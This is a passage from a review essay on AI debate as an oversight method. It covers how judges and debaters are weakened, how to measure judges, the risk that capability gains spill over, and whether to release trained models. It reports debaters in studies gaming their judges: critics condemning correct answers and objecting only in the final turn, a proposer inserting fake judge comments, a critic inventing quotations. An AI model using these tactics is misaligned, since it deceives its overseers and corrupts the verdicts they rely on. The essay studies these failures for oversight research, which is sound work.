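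Wells and colleagues had the same difficulty. They wanted tasks where quality was meaningful and easy to score, and on which large open models could still improve, but developers had already worked hard to raise scores on many of the obvious candidates. Short debates would also have helped because they cost less to run. They were still asking readers to suggest datasets when they published their results.

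### Making a model weak

Researchers usually make the judge weaker than the debaters by choosing an older or smaller model. This resembles a company using its previous model to supervise the next one, but it is less like people supervising AI. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so the gap between them may differ in kind from the gap between a person and a superhuman system. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that weak models may also respond differently to arguments than people do.

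The debater may not be more capable than the judge at the start of an experiment. Kenton and colleagues' judge was initially slightly better at solving the problems than the debater, which overtook it only after some training. A run that stopped very early would therefore not have tested a judge weaker than the debater.

Researchers can weaken a model without replacing it by limiting its reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues did with their judge in one set of experiments. This isolates the effect of less time to think. However, a model forced to answer quickly may make careless errors that a less capable model with time to think wouldn't, and researchers can't assume that debate corrects the two models' errors equally well.

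Withholding information lets researchers use a strong model as the judge, since even a very capable model can't quote a story it hasn't read. It also works with human judges. But findings from a judge who lacks information may not apply to one who has all of it and can't understand it.

Some experiments don't need a weak judge. Wells and colleagues think AI companies may prefer to use their best model as the judge, as long as they trust it. They see value in studying both arrangements but suggest that studies with human judges may be a better way to learn how people could oversee stronger AI.

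### The dispute over the 768-token limit

Weakening the debaters is more controversial than weakening the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH and limited each piece of text it generated, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words. Kenton and colleagues argue that the model had already nearly saturated MATH, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially. Kenton and colleagues' own experiment needed no such limit, because neither solving the problems nor criticising the solutions was saturated.

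Their explanation of the limit is a guess about another team's reasons. Wells and colleagues mention the limit while estimating the cost of a training run, which it clearly affects. A full debate had six pieces of text of up to 768 tokens each, or about 4,600 tokens in total. If the limit were ten times higher, debates that used all of it would cost roughly ten times as much to generate. Cost and saturation could both have influenced the decision.

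There is good evidence the task was easy for the model. Wells and colleagues used only the two hardest levels of MATH, yet Qwen already judged the solutions nearly perfectly, so a critic could add little. In Engels and colleagues' terms, the model was close to the upper plateau of the curve. Limiting its reasoning can move it back to the sloping part, and proposer accuracy did rise during training.

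However, some of that rise may have come from learning to fit a solution into 768 tokens rather than from getting better at mathematics. The short limit could also have strengthened the critic's incentive to bluff, since finding a real mistake takes more reasoning than bluffing does.

The bluffing can't be entirely due to the limit, because Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with a stronger model that could reason privately at length. The two teams disagree about how well debate works once researchers have balanced the game, and Kenton and colleagues' experiment is more informative on that point.

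Limiting reasoning may have an advantage that neither team discusses. If a model can already solve a problem given time to think, training it to solve it in 768 tokens mostly recovers an existing ability. The training may make the model more efficient, which is also a capability gain, but it is less likely to produce an ability that no existing system has. This could give a team concerned about spillover a reason to accept the limit, even though it makes the results less representative.

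Kenton and colleagues avoided saturation by using a private set of mathematics problems and a Gemini model. Most academic teams have neither, so the criticism doesn't help them find a suitable task. They could write new problems, but they would need to check the answers carefully, and developers might train on the problems once they were public.

### Testing a proposed toy task

Before starting, a team should write down each finding it hopes to report, whether it expects the finding to hold for a stronger model, and why. Wells and colleagues usefully distinguish the rules of a debate, such as who speaks last and what earns a reward, from its starting conditions, such as the prompts and the models' initial weights. They expect lessons about the rules to still hold after longer training, while the effects of the starting conditions may fade. They call this distinction loose, but it works fairly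 well on results from existing experiments.

| Finding | Would it hold for a stronger model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Players reveal useless evidence when both have committed to the same answer. | Yes, under the same scoring rule. | Neither player can gain by revealing anything better. |
| A critic paid to win learns to condemn correct answers. | Probably, unless the rules restrain it. | Two teams saw this with different models and judges. |
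| The judge's verdicts collapse after about 50 training steps. | The timing would not. | With a stronger judge, Wells and colleagues saw a slower and milder decline. |
| Averaging over random evidence works almost as well as debate. | Not on most other tasks. | Random parts of a picture are unusually informative. |
| Lies about the digits 8 and 9 succeed most often. | No. | The players could not reveal blank pixels. |

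Suppose a team plans to train a small open model to debate logic puzzles. The team will penalise the critic whenever the proposer shows that an objection is false, so that the critic doesn't object to everything. Wells and colleagues suggest a penalty of this kind.

If the critic learns to avoid the penalty by making objections too vague to disprove, a stronger critic could probably do the same. The team would have found a flaw in the rule using a small model, and could fix it before anyone trained a larger one.

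The team learns less if the penalty works, because a stronger critic might invent specific objections that are false but too complicated for the proposer to disprove. The team could report that the penalty worked for models of this size, but it would need to test a stronger critic before claiming more. It could start by prompting one to make deceptive objections, which requires no further training.

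An increase in proposer accuracy would be the result least likely to carry over to a stronger model. The size of the increase would depend on how much room the puzzles left for improvement, how well the small model could already solve them and how easily the judge made mistakes, all of which would be different with the stronger model.

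## Choosing what to measure and what to report

A debate experiment with an answer key can measure how well the judge decides, how well the proposer answers, or both. Measures of the judge bear more directly on oversight, while a rise in proposer accuracy is itself a capability gain. A team worried about spillover therefore has a reason to prioritize measuring the judge, but a study that reports only the judge's results can mislead its readers.

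### Measuring the judge

When a judge accepts or rejects an answer, there are four possible outcomes. It can accept a correct answer (a true positive, TP), reject a correct one (a false negative, FN), accept a wrong one (a false positive, FP) or reject a wrong one (a true negative, TN). Researchers combine the counts in different ways:

- Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
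- The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts: FP / (FP + TN).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects.
- Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores. The F1 score for correct answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the one for wrong answers is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0:

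MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Proposer accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), so it doesn't depend on the verdicts.

Suppose a proposer writes 100 answers and 70 are correct. Before training, the judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The team then trains the proposer to win the judge's approval, which makes it more persuasive but no more accurate. The judge now accepts 68 correct answers and 25 wrong ones.

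The share of answers accepted, which is also the proposer's average reward, rises from 70% to 93%. Judge accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. The MCC falls by more than half:

- Before: (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52
- After: (68 × 5 − 25 × 2) / √(93 × 70 × 30 × 7) ≈ 290 / 1,169 ≈ 0.25

A judge that accepted every answer would still score 70%, so a drop of 7 points in accuracy is more serious than it sounds. The table compares these judges with two others.

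| Judge | Accepts | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 80% | 76% | 33% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| After the proposer learns to persuade it | 93% | 73% | 57% | 83% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 70% | 50% | 100% | 0.41 | 0 by convention |
| After a critic learns to discredit everything | 8% | 36% | 53% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
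| Same as before training, but 91 answers are correct | 81% | 84% | 76% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.38 |

In the fourth row, the judge accepts 7 of the 70 correct answers and 1 of the 30 wrong ones. Its false positive rate is low, but its verdicts are nearly useless because it rejects most correct answers too, so a team that trains a critic shouldn't rely on that rate alone.

The last row shows a different problem. The proposer has improved, but the judge accepts six-sevenths of correct answers and a third of wrong ones, as it did before training. Judge accuracy rises by 4 points while macro-F1 and the MCC fall, even though the judge is no better or worse. Only balanced accuracy and the false positive rate stay the same.

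Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC for their 2026 training experiments because it uses all four counts, can detect a judge becoming too lenient or too harsh, and depends less than accuracy does on how many answers are correct. They define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. By that definition, the judge in the last row would count as hacked. This doesn't undermine their main result, because in their runs without a critic the MCC kept falling while the proposer also became less accurate. But a team whose proposer improves a lot should publish the four counts, so readers can tell a worse judge from a better proposer.

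*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 for a similar reason. The share of correct answers differed between its pairs of models, and consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, so plain accuracy would have favoured judges that gave the same verdict every time. The paper also reports F1 separately for wrong and correct answers. On the three pairs where debate helped, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by only 4 to 7 points for correct ones.

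They consider false positives the worse error when verdicts serve as rewards, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. This ranking is reasonable when few correct answers are rejected. When many are, as in the fourth row, correct answers are accepted barely more often than wrong ones, so the proposer can learn little from the verdicts.

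### Whether to lead with the judge or the proposer

The argument for leading with judge accuracy is partly scientific. Debate is supposed to help a weak supervisor tell good work from bad, and judge accuracy measures whether it does. Judge accuracy is the natural main result when people will use the verdict itself, for instance to decide whether to trust a piece of research.

It also draws less attention to capabilities, since a headline about a higher mathematics score encourages developers to try the method. The protection is limited because developers who train with RLAIF also want a better judge and can read the details.

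Two of the 2026 studies take the opposite view. Arcadia Alignment describes proposer accuracy as the final metric it cares about. Wells and colleagues also made it their primary measure, because they expect a deployed model to answer with no debate afterwards. On this view, the critic and the judge are used only in training, so the judge's accuracy matters much less than the proposer's.

Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can also move in opposite directions, as they did in Wells and colleagues' training run. Reporting only judge accuracy would have made the run look like a plain failure, while reporting only proposer accuracy would have hidden the fact that the critic was deceiving the judge.

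Wells and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares only about answer quality might accept a debate format in which the critic is dishonest and the judge gets worse. Wells and colleagues would still prefer a format that keeps everyone honest. They would also rather measure truthfulness or honesty than accuracy, but found these harder to define precisely.

The judge's decline matters more on tasks without an answer key, where a developer has to rely on the verdicts. Wells and colleagues suggest mixing in some questions with known answers and checking the judge on those from time to time. A developer could then detect a failing judge early, provided the judge fails in similar ways on both kinds of question.

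Kenton and colleagues report the reward, the MCC and proposer accuracy together throughout training. They say their focus is on reducing reward hacking and improving the proposer, not on making the judge more accurate. They consider the judge's stability and the proposer's sustained peak accuracy more important in practice than the extra 2 points of accuracy.

The experiments with a weakened judge suggest that the trend in the MCC may matter more than its level. With a rebuttal added, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's with a single critique, but it declined at about the same rate, and the proposer ended up almost as accurate. A single figure for the judge, measured at the end of training, would not show this trend.

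Which measure a paper should report first depends on what it claims. If the team hasn't trained any models, it can lead with the judge's results and lose little. But a team that claims its training method produces more truthful models needs to report proposer accuracy somewhere in the paper to support that claim.

### Emphasis and omission

A team that wants to limit spillover could keep a capability gain out of its paper's title and still publish every measurement. The two 2026 training studies both found that debate training made the proposer more accurate. Kenton and colleagues' title mentions only reward hacking, while Wells and colleagues' title mentions both the improvement in accuracy and the judge hacking. Neither team presents its title as a way to limit spillover.

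Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to report capabilities externalities alongside safety metrics. They don't ask for the externalities to be prominent, so a row in a table would be enough.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) deliberately left capability material out of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They tested models on questions whose answers nobody could check directly, by looking for answers that contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. In their X-risk sheet, they use one sentence to explain how the work favours safety: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper."

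They also decline to recommend any way of building AI systems. They acknowledge that people might make models more capable while trying to pass the tests, but note that this is true of all evaluation research. Still, the paper doesn't completely separate evaluating models from improving them, since its appendix includes prompts that tell a model to consider the opposite question before forecasting, which is a technique for getting more consistent answers.

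The researchers say they removed ideas for fixing contradictory forecasts. This is easier to defend than removing results, because readers can still check every claim about the contradictions. A debate paper could similarly leave out a suggestion for turning the debate format into a better way of answering questions.

Leaving out a measured rise in proposer accuracy does more damage. In the last row of the table above, judge accuracy rose from 80% to 84% only because the proposer had improved. A paper that reported only the judge's accuracy would appear to show better oversight. Readers also couldn't estimate the study's spillover, and another team might repeat the training run to find the missing number.

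Sometimes a capability finding is unrelated to the oversight result. Suppose a team testing prompts for its critic happens to find one that makes the model much better at programming. The team could leave the prompt out of its paper and disclose the omission. Readers would lose very little, as long as none of the reported debates used the prompt.

### Whether good judging is just general capability

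Leading with judge accuracy would achieve less if it were only another measure of how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to test this kind of suspicion. Their title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard capability benchmarks, and put them on a common scale.
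2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is its position along this component.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by the safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

The researchers used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models for their main results. A single component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores, so treating capability as one number is a defensible simplification. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the researchers classed correlations under 40% as low.

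Ren and colleagues tested two datasets that debate researchers use. QuALITY, a set of reading questions used in many debate experiments, had a correlation of 88.8% with capability, and GPQA, a set of science questions, had 77.7%. They conclude that both are capability benchmarks, and that many scalable oversight methods built on them tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the data. The correlation provides no direct evidence about judges, because the models in this analysis answered the questions themselves, whereas the judge in a typical QuALITY debate can't read the story.

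A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular method affects a model's capabilities. Larger models score better on QuALITY, but this doesn't mean that training a model on QuALITY debates makes it better at everything else. A low correlation doesn't prove that a method has no spillover to other capabilities, either.

The same study does show that the choice of measure matters. Ren and colleagues scored the calibration of models' confidence in two ways. On the same questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. So researchers can't assume that two measures of the judge are equally distinct from capability.

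The closest evidence on judging comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compares 20 models' scores on the R-Judge benchmark with their scores on two capability tests. R-Judge contains 571 records of AI agents at work, and the model has to decide whether each one shows unsafe behaviour. This is similar to a judge deciding whether an answer is wrong, though without a debate.

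| Measure on R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU (general knowledge) | Correlation with GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for unsafe records | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of safe records recognised as safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

More capable models were better judges overall but were hardly any better at recognizing safe records as safe. Most of their advantage therefore probably came from catching unsafe records. If debate judges are similar, the share of wrong answers they reject will rise with capability much more than the share of correct answers they accept.

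R-Judge also shows how a poor measure can overstate a judge's ability. Its official score is the F1 for unsafe records alone. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores 2π / (1 + π). On R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so such a model scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could grade. Macro-F1 would halve that score, because it averages the F1 for unsafe records with the F1 for safe records, which would be zero.

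Llama 3.1 8B, which Wells and colleagues used as their weak judge, recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe in this test. The task was different from theirs and involved no critic, but the result suggests that the model may label records unsafe too readily even before anyone tries to persuade it. A team could run a similar test on a prospective judge before starting any training.

These correlations are unreliable when few models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU scores and the ability to recognise safe records in their first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20 models. A separate trade-off between two safety benchmarks appeared strong with seven models but disappeared with 18. Most debate studies use too few judges to show whether judging skill correlates with capability.

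Other work suggests that how closely safety scores follow general capability depends on what the benchmark tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety on tests of what models choose to do. Judging is a skill, so it is more likely to follow capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability tend to rank models alike, while those for the same safety concept do not. The paper does not take this as a sign of bad benchmarks, since safety concepts may have many dimensions. Still, a judge that does well in mathematics debates may not do well in debates about research.

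When researchers compare different judges, judge accuracy partly measures the judges' own capability. Comparing debate with consultancy using the same judge removes most of this problem, because the judge's ability is equal in both conditions. A good headline figure is then debate's improvement over consultancy, rather than the judge's total score.

That improvement might also depend on capability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the three pairs that gained from debate were also the most capable. To test this, researchers could run the same debates with 20 or more judges and correlate the judges' capability scores with their gains from debate. This would take no training, and nobody appears to have done it.

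### Testing the trained model on other tasks

The most direct way to measure spillover is to give the model tests unrelated to its debates, before and after training. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a similar approach, in which researchers first measure how much their method advances the safety goal, then measure its effect on things that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image benchmark.

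Their example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so ordinary models lie roughly along a line when plotted on both measures. A method that improves detection without adding accuracy lands above the line. Researchers studying debate could make the same plot with the false positive rate on one axis and performance on unrelated tasks on the other.

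For a model trained on mathematics debates, useful tests would include:

- new mathematics problems, to measure the gain on the task itself;
- programming and logic, to see whether the gain extends to other kinds of reasoning;
- factual knowledge, which debate training should hardly affect, so a large change would suggest a problem with the test;
- finding errors in other people's work, and persuading a judge it has never met, because debate rewards both.

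The last group is easy to forget, but a debater might gain nothing on standard benchmarks and still become much more persuasive. Error-finding can also improve separately from winning, as Kenton and colleagues saw when they trained a critic with the answer key.

The model should work alone in these tests, without a critic or a vote. If training limited how long it could reason, researchers should test it both with that limit and with its normal allowance. If the improvement disappears with the normal allowance, training mostly taught the model to reason more briefly.

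As with the mathematics results, it helps to compare these scores with those of a model trained by RLVR on the same problems. If both models improve equally at programming, the improvement counts as spillover from the debate-trained weights, but a developer who already uses RLVR would get no additional programming improvement by switching to debate.

Detecting small effects requires many test questions. If two models each score about 70% on separate sets of questions, each set needs about 4,000 questions before a 2-point difference exceeds the usual 95% margin of error. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number. Sampling many answers to a few questions helps less than it seems to, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that treating such answers as independent made some of their statistics overconfident. Training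 runs also differ, so the team should repeat the tests on several runs.

The team should choose the tests before training starts. Otherwise it could report only the benchmarks that didn't change, perhaps without meaning to.

The two 2026 experiments that trained proposers against a weaker judge tested them only on mathematics problems like those they had trained on, so the results don't show whether the proposers improved at anything else.

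This gap is surprising, because running a few benchmarks takes little work compared with training a model. It also means that these experiments provide no evidence on whether the gains from debate training spill over into general reasoning or stay within mathematics.

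## Deciding whether to release models, code and data

Outsiders can test a trained debater on new tasks only if its developers share the weights, but if the weights are public, people with no interest in oversight can download them too. Releasing code, prompts, transcripts, datasets or the written method involves similar trade-offs, and a team can decide on each separately.

| Item | What a reader could do with it | What outsiders can't check without it |
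|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Use the model, train it further or run it with no opponent | How it behaves on new questions |
| Training code | Repeat the run or try it on a larger model | Whether a bug or an unreported setting caused the result |
| Prompts | Run similar debates with other models | Whether the result depends on the wording |
| Transcripts and verdicts | Read the arguments, show them to a new judge or train a model to imitate them | How the debaters won |
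| Dataset | Train or test any model on it | Whether the answer key is right |
| Written method | Rebuild the experiment, with some trial and error | Whether the design supports the conclusions |

Prompts can affect results more than expected. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal repeated one programming comparison after removing four instructions from the judge's prompt, including one to treat the proposer's defence as biased. Consultancy's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while debate's rose only from 0.833 to 0.847. About half of debate's original advantage over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy.

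The same team also replaced the judge with a stronger model while keeping the debates unchanged, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. Anyone with the saved transcripts could run this test without access to the debaters.

Transcripts can also show behaviour that scores don't. Wells and colleagues published transcripts for 20 random questions at six points in training. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the proposal at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A graph of judge accuracy would show that the judge got worse, but it wouldn't show this tactic.

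A dataset can have more capability spillover than the debate code released with it. While testing debate on a programming benchmark called BigCodeBench, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. They built a corrected version, BCB+, and plan to release it. Programming tasks with reliable tests are useful for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even to developers with no interest in debate.

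### What debate researchers have released

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's release is unusually complete. It includes the prompts, the settings for each run, the saved outputs, and scripts that rebuild the results tables. They trained no models, so they had no weights to share. They built their software on code that Arnesen and colleagues had published, so the earlier release directly helped later oversight research.

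Arnesen and colleagues published all their code, but they don't mention the trained weights in their release note. Their debater is Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download, plus a small set of added weights called adapters, so releasing the adapters would amount to releasing the whole debater. They couldn't have released the judge, because they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, which doesn't give customers the weights.

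Khan and colleagues published their code too. They warn in their impact statement that applying supervision incorrectly can make malicious behaviour harder to detect, but the warning concerns using such methods, not publishing them. The code and data for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are also public. Wells and colleagues put their full prompts in a repository and the transcripts on a separate web page.

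The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues is much harder to repeat. They printed their prompts and used a publicly available judge, but the mathematics problems, the training algorithm and the debater are private. Outsiders therefore can't directly test why the results differ from those of Wells and colleagues, for example by giving the same Gemini debater a 768-token limit. Kenton and colleagues describe the dataset and the algorithm as proprietary, and their main text gives no reason for keeping them private, so this isn't evidence that they were trying to limit spillover.

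Publication rules let teams decide whether to release their work. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist, which *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reproduces. The checklist encourages authors to release code and data but accepts "No" as an answer. Reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

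### What private weights protect

Once a team has published its method, keeping the weights private does little more than make anyone copying the work pay for one successful training run. That run cost Wells and colleagues about $250. They used an open model and a training service that charges by the token, so someone copying them wouldn't need to own suitable hardware.

The written method can be worth much more than the weights, because it spares others the failed attempts. Kenton and colleagues explain how they train every turn of a debate at once:

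1. Pick one turn at random.
2. Generate a single version of each turn before it.
3. Generate several versions of the chosen turn.
4. Play each version through to a verdict.
5. Update the model using only the chosen turn.

They also report two approaches that didn't work, so another team can skip testing them. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

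Suppose a team would need 20 runs to find a setup that works, but might need only one with the published method. At $250 a run, the method would save the team $4,750 and the weights would save another $250. At $1 million a run, the method would save $19 million and the weights $1 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why keeping the weights private protects more as runs get more expensive, and why publishing the method may still give away more than releasing the weights.

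Copying a result obtained with a frontier model also requires a comparable model to start from. The public can't download the Gemini model that Kenton and colleagues trained, so most people couldn't reproduce their debater. Other frontier developers could apply the published method to their own models. Keeping the weights private therefore does least to stop the companies most able to use a debate method to make AI more capable, and does more to prevent misuse by people who couldn't train such a model themselves.

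Teams with no oversight aim already publish models trained through debate. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, released the code and trained models from a project to improve reasoning through multi-agent debate. Liang (2026), in *Mixture of Debaters*, published code for a multi-agent system that reportedly beats single models on multimodal benchmarks. Someone who wants a small model that reasons better because of debate can already get one elsewhere, so an oversight team would prevent little by withholding its own. However, multi-agent debate usually has no judge to persuade, so these releases don't necessarily provide the skill at persuading a judge that an oversight team's debater may have learned.

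### Persuasive debaters

Debate training may make a model better at convincing people of falsehoods, which could be a reason to withhold the model even if the training doesn't make it better at mathematics. Arcadia Alignment worries that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues' fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only learned to imitate transcripts. They also tested a judge that was not used in training, GPT-4o. Across different stages of training, debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. Apparently, the debaters had learned arguments that worked on judges in general, while the consultants had learned more about one judge's weaknesses. This is encouraging for oversight, since the debaters also quoted more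 evidence, but it suggests their persuasiveness could carry over to other audiences.

Kenton and colleagues' models learned some plainly deceptive tactics. Without a critic, the proposer began inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. In debates with the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer. A person would probably notice a fake comment from the judge, but might not check every quotation. Neither team tested its trained debaters on people, so it is unclear how persuasive people would find them.

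Other evidence suggests that models argue less well for falsehoods. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), researchers found that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their beliefs. They warn that models could still subtly manipulate users, and they published their code.

High judge accuracy in debates also doesn't show that a debater is safe to release. Someone who downloads it can run it without an opponent, as in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues' judges became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

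The risk of releasing a trained debater depends on what people can already use. A small trained debater may be less convincing than a large model that anyone can download. A team could check by having its debater, the same model before debate training, and a strong public model each try to convince human readers of false answers, with no opponent. If the debater is no more convincing than the public model, its persuasiveness gives the team little reason to withhold the weights.

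Before training, the team should also think about release. If the proposer and the critic share weights, as they do in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, anyone who receives the proposer also receives the critic. Training the two separately would double the memory required but would let the team release the proposer and keep the critic private.

### Delayed and restricted release

**Delayed release** has a well-known precedent in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, so it released the model in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. By August, two outside researchers had trained and published their own model of the largest size. A delay works only until someone else trains a comparable model, which might take days for a $250 run with a published method. For a more expensive run, the team could make release depend on a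 condition instead of a date, such as whether a freely available model is equally accurate and persuasive.

**Access for named researchers** also has a precedent in safety research. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan advised researchers who study how neural networks work internally to publish low-risk work widely, but to share work with high capabilities potential with only a few trusted people first.

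This would suit a debater based on a frontier model, because some of the most important checks require the weights. For example, outsiders need them to train the critic further against a fixed proposer. They would also need copies saved during training to repeat Kenton and colleagues' contests between earlier and later versions. The team could instead host the model and let researchers send it questions, which is safer, but the team would then have to run any further training for them.

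**Transcripts without weights** are enough for many checks on the judge, but they can pass on some of the debater's skill to a model trained on them. Arnesen and colleagues first trained their debater on 2,574 speeches from two earlier studies, most of them by GPT-4 Turbo debaters from Khan and colleagues' experiments. After this training alone, the debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 67% after self-play. They also used human verdicts from the two studies to train their judge. This was oversight research, but someone could use the same transcripts to train a model to persuade people.

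Publishing only a small sample gives others very little data to train on. Wells and colleagues' 20 published questions give readers a good sense of how the debaters behaved, but they are too few to check the reported accuracy. If the judge was right on half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 percentage points.

Some researchers attach conditions to transcripts. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) advises that any public release of its transcripts or code leave out model weights, list the prompts and models, and explain that the material is for research only. *Belief Engine* (2026) used a collection of human transcripts licensed for non-commercial research only, and did not redistribute it. Both papers give these conditions in sections about licences and existing materials, not about spillover.

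A research-only licence might deter a company that wants to avoid legal trouble, but it can't stop anyone from downloading the files. It would also be hard to prove that a company had trained a model on a few thousand debate speeches, so a team that is seriously worried about misuse shouldn't rely on a licence alone.

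## Whether the caution costs too much scientific value

Most ways of limiting spillover also make a debate experiment less informative. If researchers don't train the debaters, the debaters never adapt to the judge, and outsiders can't fully test a model whose weights are private. Whether researchers should accept these losses depends on how much harm they think a capability gain does, and safety researchers have disagreed about that for years.

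### The argument over avoiding capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to avoid general capability gains. Developers are already making models more capable, and some kinds of safety improve as a result. On this view, a safety team contributes only the improvement that would not have happened without it.

The comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, include both sides of the argument. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people talk about capabilities and alignment as separate directions when "they're almost the same thing", and that progress on each had helped the other.

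A commenter who had done early research on RLHF rejected part of this. The commenter argued that weak AI systems were never going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner doesn't make anyone safer. What matters is how safe AI systems are by the time they have dangerous abilities. But the commenter agreed that a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful, and thought that avoiding all such work "would be a bad idea" because researchers would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI adoption.

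A commenter who shared Hendrycks and Mazeika's view replied that plenty of safety problems don't involve this trade-off, such as detecting anomalies or finding hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. The commenter accepted that the goal is a good ratio of safety to capabilities, but didn't want researchers to choose projects by estimating that ratio. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, the commenter argued, and competition and wishful thinking distort their estimates, so a simple rule of minimizing capability gains would lead to better decisions.

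The RLHF researcher thought the ratio was the wrong goal too. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities. The first has the better ratio, but the RLHF researcher would choose the second, because the value of a project is closer to:

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. The first project scores 1 and the second scores 10 − X, so the second is better if X is less than 9. Neither commenter proposed a value for X. The RLHF researcher complained that people who worry about externalities hadn't produced reasonable estimates of the harms and benefits.

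Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Companies struggle to sell models that are unreliable or confidently state falsehoods, so the RLHF researcher counted work on robustness and honesty as having externalities. The advocate of avoidance replied that a more valuable product isn't necessarily a more capable one. Safer products might attract some investment, but so might any public discussion of AI risk, and neither is a reason to give up on safety.

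Under the advocate's definition, a debate study that improved the judge's verdicts but left the debaters unchanged would have no capability externality, even if companies would pay for better verdicts. A study that made the proposer better at mathematics in general would have one under either definition.

The advocate also thought researchers should use results to decide what counts as safety work. If research on adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else. This rule is awkward for debate because, if debate became the best way to train models on open-ended tasks, safety researchers would have to abandon it just as it became most useful for oversight.

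The two commenters were closer on one kind of caution. The RLHF researcher was more sympathetic to the idea that safety teams shouldn't build larger models early to study their problems. The capability gain would be bigger because it would be deliberate, and researchers could do most of the same studies later, when such models existed anyway. A debate team could follow this advice by training an existing model and accepting whatever capabilities it gains from the debates.

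Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh take a position between the two in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023). They advise governments and foundations to start with the alignment work that most reduces large-scale risks for each increase in usefulness. As funding grows and the best opportunities run out, the next best project may reduce those risks less for the same increase. Under this approach, the decision to fund a debate study depends partly on what else the money could pay for.

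They give debate as an example of a technique that both reduces risk and makes AI more useful, because Irving and colleagues described how it can improve accuracy at classifying images. The example is weak because the image game in their 2018 paper didn't produce a better image classifier.

### Christiano's case for useful safety work

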